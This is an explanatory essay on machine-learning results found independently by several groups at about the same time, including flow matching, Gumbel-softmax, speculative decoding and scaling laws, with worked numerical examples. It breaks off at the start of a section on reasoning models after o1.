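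Nothing else published around that time has most of the features on this list, so the Transformer has no true duplicate. The closest work is ConvS2S, which a Facebook team released about a month earlier. Like Google's Transformer, it removed recurrence, which both teams had identified as a bottleneck, and it used attention and position encodings. But it processed text with convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbours, so connecting two distant words took more steps the further apart they were. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, against 25.2 for ConvS2S, with about a third of the training computation.

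In September 2017 Tao Shen and colleagues posted DiSAN, a network for representing sentences that used attention without recurrence or convolutions. The Transformer had been public for three months by then, and they compared their method with its multi-head attention. Because the Transformer came out first, we can't know how many other teams were close. Vaswani and colleagues claimed only that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone. Many of the parts were already in use, so several groups could plausibly have taken that step within a year or so. It's much less clear that anyone would have arrived at the Transformer's full design, which later researchers adopted mostly intact.

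### Exact attention with less memory

Self-attention compares every position with every other, so a text of *n* tokens produces *n*² scores for each head in each layer, or about 268 million for a text of 16,384 tokens. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) identifies this table of scores as the main memory bottleneck for long texts.

In December 2021 Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, pointed out that a program doesn't have to store the table. It can go through the items in order while keeping a running total of the weights and a running weighted sum of the values, and divide one by the other at the end. To stop the exponentials from growing too large, it subtracts the largest score so far and rescales the old totals whenever a new maximum appears. *ATTENTION2D* (2025) gives the general formulas. For "the black cat", the totals are:

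| After reading | Largest score | Total weight | Weighted sum | Sum ÷ weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| black | 1 | 1.368 | 23.68 | 17.31 |
| cat | 3 | 1.185 | 33.20 | 28.02 |

The answer is again 28.02. At 16,384 tokens, Rabe and Staats cut the extra memory attention needs by a factor of 59 when running a model and 32 when computing derivatives, at close to the usual speed.

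Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention about five and a half months later, in May 2022. It also works through the scores in blocks and never stores the full table, but they had a different aim. They wanted speed, and they got it by reducing traffic between a graphics processor's large, slow memory and its small, fast one. They reported training the language model GPT-2 about three times as fast as with existing software.

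This pair is not a duplicate discovery. Dao and colleagues cite Rabe and Staats and compare the two algorithms in an appendix. Neither team was the first to use running totals. In 2018, Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein of the chipmaker Nvidia published a way of computing softmax with a running maximum. Rabe and Staats, or people before them, deserve credit for saving memory, and Dao's team deserves credit for the increase in speed. FlashAttention became much better known, probably because most users cared at least as much about speed as about memory.

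### Stretching positions to longer texts

Vaswani and colleagues had hoped that their sine waves would let a model handle longer texts than it had trained on. Later models used a related scheme, rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, but they still failed on longer texts. A model trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens was never trained on the angles for position 5,000, and its attention scores there can be badly wrong.

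In June 2023 a hobbyist who goes by kaiokendev posted a simple remedy, which was to scale down the positions. To handle 8,192 tokens, the program multiplies every position by one quarter, so position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and position 3 becomes 0.75. The rotation formula accepts fractions, and after a little further training the model works with the closer spacing. Later that month Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same rule as "position interpolation". It changes position *m* to *m* · *L*/*L*′, where *L* is the original limit and *L*′ is the new one.

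The two formulas are identical, so this is a clear case of duplication. Chen and colleagues describe the hobbyist's post as concurrent and write that they learned of it just before their own release. Their work went well beyond the post: they extended models with up to 65 billion weights, reached 32,768 tokens, and gave a mathematical argument for why squeezing positions is safer than running past the old limit. They could hardly have done all of that in the short time after the post, although their own statement is the only evidence of when they had the idea. Both sides started from rotary encoding and Meta's LLaMA models, whose weights had been circulating since that spring. The shared idea was a single multiplication, which a person without a laboratory could find as soon as a suitable model was available.

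### Skipping most of the text

Saving memory does not reduce the number of comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested comparing each position only with its neighbours, but a fixed neighbourhood misses relevant passages outside it. In February 2025 two Chinese companies published methods that choose the relevant passages while the model runs. DeepSeek's paper on Native Sparse Attention (NSA) appeared on 16 February and Moonshot's on Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) on 18 February.

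Both methods divide the text into blocks, score a summary of each block against the query, and run ordinary attention only inside the best-scoring blocks. A text of 64,000 tokens, for example, divides into 125 blocks of 512. If the method selects ten blocks for a query, it compares the query with 5,120 tokens, or 8% of the text. Both teams also trained their models with this selection switched on, whereas earlier methods such as Quest had mostly applied it to models already trained with full attention.

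The two methods share a design but use different equations, and setting a few constants to zero would not turn one into the other. Moonshot summarizes each block by averaging its keys, which adds no new weights and makes it easy to switch between sparse and full attention. DeepSeek trains a small network to compress each block, then combines attention over the compressed blocks, attention inside the selected blocks, and attention over the most recent tokens.

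The evidence for independence is strong. Two days is too short a time to design such a method and train large models with it, and Moonshot reported that MoBA was already handling long requests in its Kimi chatbot. The two companies could still have heard about each other's plans, since they compete for the same users and engineers. They also started from similar positions, since Quest had shown in 2024 that scoring blocks could work and both companies were paying to process ever longer texts.

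## Why do several groups derive the same training method within weeks?

The two sparse attention papers of February 2025 shared a design but used different equations. In the autumn of 2022, three groups published the same equation within 29 days. It describes a way to train image generators that most researchers now call flow matching. Several other methods and theories have also come from multiple groups at about the same time. The obvious explanations are that the groups used the same mathematics, were stuck on the same problem, or had the same conference deadline.

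### From noise to an image

An image generator turns random noise into something that looks like a photograph. One way to do this is to treat an image as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. A flow model starts at a random point at time 0 and moves until it reaches an image at time 1. A neural network *v*(*x*, *t*) takes the current position and time and outputs a velocity. To generate an image, a program takes many small steps of length *h*:

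*x* ← *x* + *h* · *v*(*x*, *t*)

Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced such models in 2018 as "continuous normalizing flows". Their training method had to simulate the whole path repeatedly, which *Wavefunction Flows* (2025) calls impractically slow.

Flow matching trains the network without simulating the journey. The program picks some noise *x*₀, a training image *x*₁ and a random time *t*, and mixes them:

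*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

As *t* rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the image. Its velocity is the derivative with respect to *t*, which is *x*₁ − *x*₀. The network sees only *x*ₜ and *t* and learns to predict that velocity. Its loss is the average over many random picks, written E, of the squared error:

*L* = E ‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)‖²

In the example program that Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024) give in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, the training loop is nine lines long.

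Suppose that images have a single pixel, with *x*₀ = −1, *x*₁ = 3 and *t* = 0.25. Then *x*ₜ = 0.75 · (−1) + 0.25 · 3 = 0, and the target velocity is 4. But the pair *x*₀ = 1 and *x*₁ = −3 is also at 0 at that time, and its target is −4. The network can't tell which pair it is looking at. If the first pair comes up three times as often, an output of *v* gives an average loss of

¾(*v* − 4)² + ¼(*v* + 4)² = (*v* − 2)² + 12

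The best output is therefore 2, the average of the targets, and no amount of training removes the 12.

The average velocity of 2 works even though neither pair moves at it. If four people are at the same spot, three walking east at 4 metres per second and one walking west at 4, the net flow is the same as if all four walked east at 2. Replacing the individual velocities at each point with their average therefore gives the same density at every moment, including the last, when it matches the distribution of training images. This follows from the continuity equation, which physicists use for fluids. All three groups proved that the averaged velocity carries the noise to the data.

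### Three framings of one loss

Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) called their method rectified flow in *Flow Straight and Fast*. They wanted to move between any two collections of examples, such as noise and photographs or two styles of picture, and preferred straight paths because a program can follow one in a single step. The learned paths usually bend where training lines cross. To straighten them, they ran the trained flow, paired each starting point with the point it reached, and trained again on those pairs. In the one-pixel example, paths of a flow cannot cross, so after one round the lower noise value always leads to the lower pixel value. Straight lines between the new pairs don't cross either, so the network no longer has to average conflicting targets. With more than one pixel, the paths get straighter with each round.

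Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, allowed any smooth curve *I*ₜ that starts at *x*₀ and ends at *x*₁. They mostly used cos(π*t*/2)*x*₀ + sin(π*t*/2)*x*₁. Their loss looks different:

*G* = E[ |*v*|² − 2 *v* · ∂*I*ₜ/∂*t* ]

Adding |∂*I*ₜ/∂*t*|², which does not depend on the network, turns this loss into the squared difference between *v* and the velocity of the curve *I*ₜ. If *I*ₜ is a straight line, the same *v* minimizes both this loss and the rectified flow loss.

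Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, started from probabilities. They imagined a cloud of noise that shrinks onto one training image and worked out the cloud's velocity. They then proved that training on one image at a time gives the same gradients as training on the full velocity, which can't be computed. The one-pixel sum above is a small case of that proof, since the leftover 12 does not depend on *v*. Their clouds could shrink along the curved paths of earlier methods or along straight ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the straight paths scored 6.35 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 8.06 for the curved ones. The straight paths also took 142 runs of the network to generate an image, instead of 183.

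| Paper | First posted | Main path from *x*₀ to *x*₁ | Change needed to get *x*₁ − *x*₀ as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7 September 2022 | (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁ | None |
| Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden | 30 September 2022 | Any smooth curve *I*ₜ | Make *I*ₜ a straight line |
| Lipman and colleagues | 6 October 2022 | (1 − (1 − σ)*t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁ | Set the final width of the cloud, σ, to 0 |

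Which version is most general depends on the kind of generality. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden built their theory around arbitrary curves and arbitrary starting distributions. Liu and colleagues also covered arbitrary curves, in an extension, and allowed *x*₀ and *x*₁ to come in matched pairs, which their straightening method requires. Lipman and colleagues worked out only paths that start from Gaussian noise, although their main theorem covers more. The interpolant framework later included extra noise along the path, and in that form it covers both flow matching and diffusion models, according to *Universal Inverse Distillation for Matching Models with Real-Data Supervision (No GANs)* (2025).

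*Velocity Scheduled Flow Matching* (2026) reports that most later work, including the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, keeps the straight line, which is the special case that all three had in common.

### What the three groups already had

Liu and colleagues, Lipman and colleagues, and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden all published at ICLR 2023. Abstracts were due by 21 September 2022 and full papers by 28 September. Lipman's group must therefore have had a full paper within three weeks of the first preprint, though its own preprint appeared a week after the deadline. The group's largest reported model trained for 500,000 steps of about 1,500 images each. Three weeks would have been very little time to develop the theory, run the experiments and write the paper starting from someone else's preprint. Lipman and colleagues describe the other two papers as concurrent, and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden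 discuss the papers by Liu's and Lipman's groups as "co-incident works".

Each group had also done earlier work that pointed towards the result, which is better evidence of independence than anyone's acknowledgements. Lipman had co-written two attempts to train flows without simulation, in 2021 and 2022. One needed integrals that were hard to estimate for large images, and the other gave biased gradients. Vanden-Eijnden had published on flows between probability distributions in 2010, and two of the rectified flow authors had just released a paper on diffusion bridges, which are random paths with fixed endpoints.

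The common precursor was the diffusion model, which was already used in the best image generators. Researchers add noise to images in small steps and train a network to undo it. In November 2020 Yang Song and colleagues showed that a diffusion model can also generate images by following a velocity field, with no randomness after the start. The field defines curved paths, and Liu and colleagues proved that it is a special case of their own framework. By early 2021, readers of Song's paper knew that simple regression could train a flow, at least for one family of curves. They still had to notice that they could choose the curve themselves and drop the theory of random processes.

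Peluchetti (2021), in *Non-Denoising Forward-Time Diffusions*, had already worked out most of the method. He used diffusion bridges to build the process that turns noise into data, and showed that the usual argument about reversing a noising process was unnecessary. As the noise in a bridge shrinks to zero, the bridge becomes a straight line, and Lipman, Havasi and colleagues describe straight-line flow matching as a limiting case of the bridge method. Peluchetti's manuscript is dated 18 November 2021, and Lipman's 2022 paper cites him. The manuscript reached arXiv only in December 2023, so a chronology based on arXiv would put him last.

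The three groups duplicated a fairly small step, and others took similar steps. *Wavefunction Flows* counts action matching, from October 2022, as a fourth independent version. Action matching trains a single function whose slope gives the velocity, so it is closely related to the other three but uses a different loss.

### Shorter derivations

Random choices have produced two well-known duplicates. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from it. One network outputs the mean μ and spread σ of each number in the code, and the program draws a random value *z*. Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw, but it can pass through

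*z* = μ + σε

where ε is random noise drawn separately. If μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.2, then *z* = 2.6, and raising σ by 0.1 raises *z* by 0.12. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted this method on 20 December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted theirs 27 days later. In a later version of their paper, Kingma and Welling wrote that the other team had worked independently.

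Both teams built on variational inference, a way of approximating probabilities that are too hard to compute, and on the Helmholtz machine of 1995, which paired an encoding network with a decoding network. They also used a method of differentiating through randomness that operations researchers had used since about 1980 to study queues and factories. One of its pioneers was Larry Ho, the control theorist who had been sceptical of Werbos's thesis.

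The formula works for continuous codes but not for a choice among separate options, such as one word out of three. A known trick makes such a choice by adding a particular kind of random noise to the logarithm of each option's probability and picking the option with the largest sum. But picking the largest has no useful derivative, as *Memory Networks* had found. On 2 November 2016 Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh posted a formula that replaces this step with a softmax of the sums divided by a temperature τ. Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole posted the same formula a day later. For sums of 1, 0 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and a temperature of 0.1 puts almost all the weight on the third option.

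Two teams gave the same distribution different names, Concrete and Gumbel-softmax, so a keyword search for either name could miss the other paper. Jang and colleagues, who called it Gumbel-softmax, acknowledged the other paper as an independent discovery. Both teams built on the variational autoencoder and the noise trick, and Maddison, from the Concrete team, had used the trick in a well-known 2014 paper. The teams had members at DeepMind and Google Brain, which shared a parent company, so they may have heard of each other's work, but not through the preprints.

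Speculative decoding also came from two parts of that company. A large language model writes one token at a time, and most of the delay comes from moving its weights through memory. It can check several tokens at once in about the time it takes to write one. In speculative decoding, a small model therefore drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them. If the small model gives a token probability *q* and the large one gives it *p*, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large one did.

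Suppose the small model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The program always accepts "dog" and accepts "cat" half the time, so "cat" ends up with probability 0.3. The rejected 0.3 goes to "dog", raising it to 0.7, so the output probabilities match the large model's exactly.

Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google posted this rule on 30 November 2022, and Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted it 64 days later. The DeepMind team wrote that it had worked concurrently and independently and that the core idea was the same, and the Google team later also called DeepMind's version independent. Sixty-four days would have been enough to reimplement the method, so the case for independence depends more on these statements than it does for Gumbel-softmax. The common precursor was a 2018 Google paper on drafting several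 tokens and keeping those the full model would have chosen.

### Theories of what networks do

Two other clusters produced explanations instead of methods. In spring 2018 four groups described what happens when a network with one hidden layer becomes extremely wide. One can picture each hidden unit as a particle whose position is its weights, so training moves the particles. With infinitely many particles, only their density matters, and it follows a continuity equation of the kind used in flow matching.

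Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen posted their version on 18 April. Two more followed in early May, one from Grant Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden and the other from Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach posted theirs on 24 May. The four papers share a limiting equation but prove different things about it. For example, Mei's group bounded the error from using a finite number of units, while Chizat and Bach gave conditions under which training, if it converges, reaches the best possible network. The mathematics came from the theory of gases and had been available since the 1960s. Vanden-Eijnden belongs to both this cluster and the flow matching one, presumably because he already knew the equation from physics.

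The second cluster concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. Three groups proposed in late 2022 that a Transformer does this by carrying out something like gradient descent inside its layers. Take a rule that predicts *y* as *wx* and start with *w* = 0. One step of training on examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) gives *w* = η Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so for a new input *q* the prediction is

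η Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *q*) *y*ᵢ

This is attention without the softmax, with the examples' inputs as keys and their answers as values. It has the same form as the memory Schmidhuber described in 1992. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with η = 0.1, one step gives *w* = 1 and predicts 3 for an input of 3. A second layer can take a second step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct 6.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues posted their paper on 28 November, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues on 15 December, and Damai Dai and colleagues on 20 December. The three papers share only the general idea. Akyürek's team built Transformers that could carry out several standard algorithms, and compared trained Transformers with those algorithms. Von Oswald's team found that small trained models came close to the one-step formula. Dai's team applied a similar formula to GPT models working on real text.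 Lingfeng Shen and colleagues disputed that interpretation in 2023.

In August 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues published an experiment that trained small Transformers on this kind of prediction problem. Akyürek's and von Oswald's teams both started from that experiment, and both included Google researchers. Akyürek's paper appeared at ICLR 2023, so a version existed by the submission deadline of 28 September, two months before the preprint. The gap between the first two papers was longer than the 17 days between their preprints.

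### Image captioning as a contrast

In late 2014, at least six groups announced systems that could describe a photograph in a sentence. Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles posted theirs in early October. Toronto's came on 10 November, Google's and Berkeley's on 17 November, and Microsoft's a day later. Stanford's also became public in November, and its preprint followed in December.

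Researchers could build an image-captioning system from existing parts without deriving anything new. Networks that recognised objects had been available since 2012, and anyone could download one already trained. Recurrent networks that wrote sentences had just started to work well in translation, and new public datasets paired many thousands of photographs with captions. Google's researchers described their design as a translation system that took a picture instead of a French sentence, with an image network replacing the encoder.

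The systems shared a basic idea and a capability, but their methods differed in nearly every detail, not just in notation. Google's system fed the picture to its sentence generator once, at the start, while Baidu's supplied it again at every word. Stanford's first learned which phrases went with which parts of a picture. Microsoft's used no recurrent network. It detected likely words, assembled them into many candidate sentences and ranked the results.

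### What explains the timing?

Deadlines account for some of the closeness. The table gives the closest relevant deadline for each cluster.

| Cluster | First public versions | Deadline | Did the papers share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | October–December 2014 | 14 November 2014 (CVPR, a computer vision conference) | Most did |
| Variational autoencoders | 20 December 2013; 16 January 2014 | 20 December 2013 (ICLR) | No, the second went to ICML |
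| Gumbel-softmax | 2 and 3 November 2016 | 4 November 2016 (ICLR) | Yes |
| Wide networks | 18 April–24 May 2018 | 18 May 2018 (NeurIPS) | Two of four groups |
| Flow matching | 7 September–6 October 2022 | 28 September 2022 (ICLR) | Yes |
| In-context learning | 28 November–20 December 2022 | None in common | No |
| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022; 2 February 2023 | None in common | No |

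A deadline can make two discoveries look closer in time than they were. If one team finishes a result in June but holds it until ICLR's autumn deadline, and another team reaches the same result in September, both will post in the same week. The Gumbel-softmax papers appeared one day apart, but the discoveries could have been made months apart. Deadlines come round every year, though, so they can't explain why flow matching appeared in 2022 and not in 2020, or the clusters in the last two rows.

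A shared bottleneck explains why several groups were looking for faster methods. Everyone who trained flows knew that simulation was too slow, and companies that ran large language models were paying for slow text generation. But the problem with flows had been common knowledge for four years, so the bottleneck alone doesn't explain the timing. Speculative decoding fits this explanation better, because the cost of generating text rose sharply as models grew, and both teams were working with very large models.

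The mathematics best explains why the equations match. Once a group decides to fit a velocity by squared error along a given path, there is only one best answer. Similarly, once a group insists that a small model's drafts must not change the large model's output, no rule for a single token can accept a draft with probability higher than min(1, *p*/*q*). The captioning teams had no such constraint, and their systems varied because many designs can produce a decent sentence. But most of this mathematics was decades old and could have been used much earlier, so it does not explain the timing.

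A recent common precursor seems to determine the year of discovery by making the last step short. Song's paper came 22 months before rectified flow, and Peluchetti's manuscript came less than ten months before it. The captioning systems appeared within months of the first good neural translators, and Garg's experiment came out less than two months before the deadline that Akyürek's team met. The wide-network papers fit this pattern least well. Their equation was half a century old, and networks with one hidden layer were nearly as old as the perceptron. But by 2018, many theorists were trying to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples learned so well, and infinite width was a natural place to start.

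## Were the scaling laws discovered more than once?

A scaling law is a power-law relation between a model's error and its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers find these laws by measurement, whereas the groups behind flow matching derived their formula from mathematics that largely determined its form. Researchers at Bell Labs fitted a scaling law to neural networks in 1993, and a team at Baidu fitted the same kind of curve in 2017, apparently without knowing about the earlier work. Groups at MIT and OpenAI then published formulas combining size and data within four months of each other. Far fewer groups have tested such a formula on the largest models, for which one training run can cost millions of dollars.

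### A power law with a floor

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. If a model's error is proportional to *D*^−0.1, where *D* is the amount of data, ten times as much data cuts the error by about a fifth, whether the increase is from a million words to ten million or from a billion to ten billion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so researchers can fit the line to small, cheap models and extend it to expensive ones.

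Real errors never reach zero, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. The best-known formula for language models therefore includes a floor, *E*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 models at DeepMind. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fit was faulty. They recovered 240 usable data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and obtained

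*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The DeepMind team's fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants because it averaged errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the team's lead authors confirmed this. The corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per weight instead of about 70, in line with the team's two other methods.

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so doubling the model costs as much as doubling the data. DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla had about the same budget but divided it differently. The corrected formula gives:

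| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

A compute budget is best divided when one per cent more weights or one per cent more data would lower the loss by the same amount, which happens when α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. For Chinchilla the two sides are almost equal, at about 0.028. For Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048, so one per cent more data would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as one per cent more weights.

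### From handwritten digits to language models

*Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) describes a way to avoid wasting computer time at Bell Labs. The group had several candidate networks for reading handwritten digits, and training a promising one on all 60,000 images would take three weeks. They assumed that with *l* training images, the error on new images is *a* + *b*/*l*^α and the error on the training images is *a* − *b*/*l*^α. The sum is 2*a* and the difference is 2*b*/*l*^α, so they could work out all three constants from a few measurements on smaller sets. They predicted that a modified version of LeNet, LeCun's digit reader, would make less than half as many errors as the original. They then ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

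Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of processor time for *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data. For a network of fixed size, their curve follows the Bell Labs formula in different notation. When they chose the best network for each amount of data, the exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theories had predicted 0.5 or 1. For word-based language models the exponent was about 0.066, so ten times the data cut the loss by only 14%. Better designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper.

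The Baidu team reviewed three decades of work on learning curves without citing the Bell Labs paper, and had no obvious reason to omit such a close precedent. This looks like a partial rediscovery. Both groups cite a 1992 paper by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby on the statistical physics of learning, so neither had to invent the power law. The Baidu team duplicated the step of fitting it to real networks, but its wide range of experiments and the surprisingly small exponents were new in 2017.

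In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) combined data and model size in one formula. Its core is the equation that DeepMind fitted two and a half years later. A second function, applied to that equation, keeps the predicted error of very small networks at the level of guessing. Using image classifiers with at most a sixteenth of the full number of weights and an eighth of the data, they predicted the errors of larger ones to within 4.5% on average. They also derived the most efficient ratio of model size to data, which is the condition given above for Gopher and Chinchilla in different symbols. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind justified their formula by a classical way of splitting up error, and their review of earlier scaling work does not mention Rosenfeld. They may have reinvented the formula, but they had read an OpenAI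 paper that cites Rosenfeld's.

That paper was Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their formula for size and data is

*L* = [(*N*₀/*N*)^(*a*/*b*) + *D*₀/*D*]^*b*

with *a* about 0.076 and *b* about 0.095. It matches Rosenfeld's core equation only if *b* is 1 and the floor is zero, so the two groups share a finding but not an equation. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after they had completed their own work. Nearly four months separate the preprints, which would have been long enough to borrow the idea, but the different equation gives their statement some support.

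Both groups started from the Baidu paper, and OpenAI also had a personal link to it. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, had worked at Baidu on a speech recogniser with Gregory Diamos, one of Hestness's co-authors. Hestness and colleagues cite that recogniser as an earlier example of power-law gains from data. OpenAI's power law for data therefore can't count as independent of Baidu's.

| Study | Models | Range | Earlier measurements cited |
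|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | Digit classifiers | Up to 60,000 images | None |
| Hestness and colleagues | Text, translation, image and speech networks | 95,000 to 193 million weights for speech | Several, but not Cortes |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Image and text networks | About 10,000 to 41 million weights for the largest text dataset | Hestness and others |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Mainly Transformers for text | 768 to 1.5 billion weights; 22 million to 23 billion tokens | Hestness, Rosenfeld and others |
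| Hoffmann and colleagues | Transformers for text | 70 million to 16 billion weights; 5 to 500 billion tokens | Kaplan and others |

OpenAI's main addition was an analysis of compute, the total amount of computation used in training. Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss falls as compute grows, and found that the best model size grows as about compute^0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as much data. They also found that a network's depth and width hardly matter if the number of weights stays the same. A company could use these results as a plan for building better models, which it could not easily do with the earlier papers.

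### A correction after two years

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as about the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, OpenAI's rule makes the model 29 times larger and the dataset 3.5 times larger, while DeepMind's makes both ten times larger. Developers had largely followed OpenAI's rule. GPT-3, Gopher and a model with 530 billion weights were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

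The correction took two years partly because it was expensive. DeepMind trained over 400 models and then a large one to check the prediction. The error was also hard to notice, because larger models would keep improving under either rule. A laboratory following OpenAI's advice saw steady progress and had little reason to suspect it could have done better.

DeepMind attributed the disagreement partly to how OpenAI had set the learning rate, the step size in training. Researchers usually lower it as training proceeds, and the loss improves as they do. OpenAI had used the same long schedule for every model. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. DeepMind argued that this had made training on less data look less effective than it was.

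Two groups posted a different explanation in June 2024. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the way OpenAI counted weights. A language model has a table that turns each token into a vector, and Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of both size and compute because the trends looked cleaner without it. Pearce and Song estimate that a model with a million other weights has about 4.7 million in the table, or 83% of the total. With a billion other weights, the table's share is about 5%. OpenAI's smallest models therefore looked much smaller than they were and seemed to use much less compute than they did, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with the compute budget than it should.

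Pearce and Song recalculated DeepMind's law with OpenAI's counting method and range of sizes, and got an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants or 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated OpenAI's study on two datasets. The largest cause of the discrepancy they found was also a counting problem. OpenAI had left out the compute used by the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The other two causes were that OpenAI's warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models, and that its optimizer settings did not suit every model size. After they corrected all three, their results agreed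 closely with DeepMind's. Both groups also found that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause.

Both groups found the main explanation, and the evidence that they did so independently is fairly strong. Pearce and Song describe the paper by Porian's group as concurrent. Pearce and Song worked mostly with algebra, while Porian's group ran large experiments that it could hardly have completed in the weeks between the preprints. Both groups built on the two earlier papers whose results conflicted.

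The final runs of Pearce and Song's five models took about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly 20 million times less than Chinchilla. Someone with one graphics processor could have found the counting problem in 2020, but nobody had much reason to look until DeepMind's results, which took hundreds of training runs, contradicted OpenAI's. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the gap to OpenAI's use of results from early in training rather than to the counting problem.

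### Scaling results since 2025

Much of the recent work refines the known formulas. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested DeepMind's advice against deliberate changes to the analysis and found that the advice still held. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with the way OpenAI's formula links size and data. On one large collection of training runs, the combined formula had about a third of the DeepMind formula's error when extrapolating to larger models. Both papers build openly on the published laws, so neither is a duplicate.

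A better candidate concerns diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in any order instead of always predicting the next one. In July 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that these models overtake ordinary ones when text is scarce and training repeats it many times. In August, Jinjie Ni and colleagues in Singapore reported the same crossover, although they criticised the Carnegie Mellon team's methods. The Singapore group's experiments included models with billions of weights, which they probably could not have planned and trained in the few weeks after the first preprint.

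### Seeing a pattern and paying to test it

A power law is easy to observe. Anyone can train a network on a tenth, a fifth and half of a dataset and plot the results. Rosenfeld and colleagues list several groups that did this before them, including one working on medical images.

Testing whether the line continues well beyond the measurements takes far more computation. The Bell Labs group's test took three weeks of computer time. Three decades later, OpenAI used almost the same formula, with compute in place of the number of images, to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was accurate even though it was based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Because large models are expensive to train, DeepMind had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate sizes.

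Teams at Google and DeepSeek later also found that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. Both teams already knew DeepMind's answer, so their studies were replications, but they show that at least three companies could afford such work by early 2024. Companies that pay for large studies have a commercial reason to keep the results private, so some duplicate discoveries may be unpublished.

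### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that works through a problem in a long passage of text before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and makes similar outputs more likely. Its accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI published charts of both trends and a few samples of the model's reasoning, but not the details of its training method.

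Other researchers already knew part of this. Between 31 July and 6 August 2024, groups led by Bradley Brown, Yangzhen Wu and Charlie Snell posted three papers on how accuracy improves when a model makes more attempts at a problem or searches for longer. None of them used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length.

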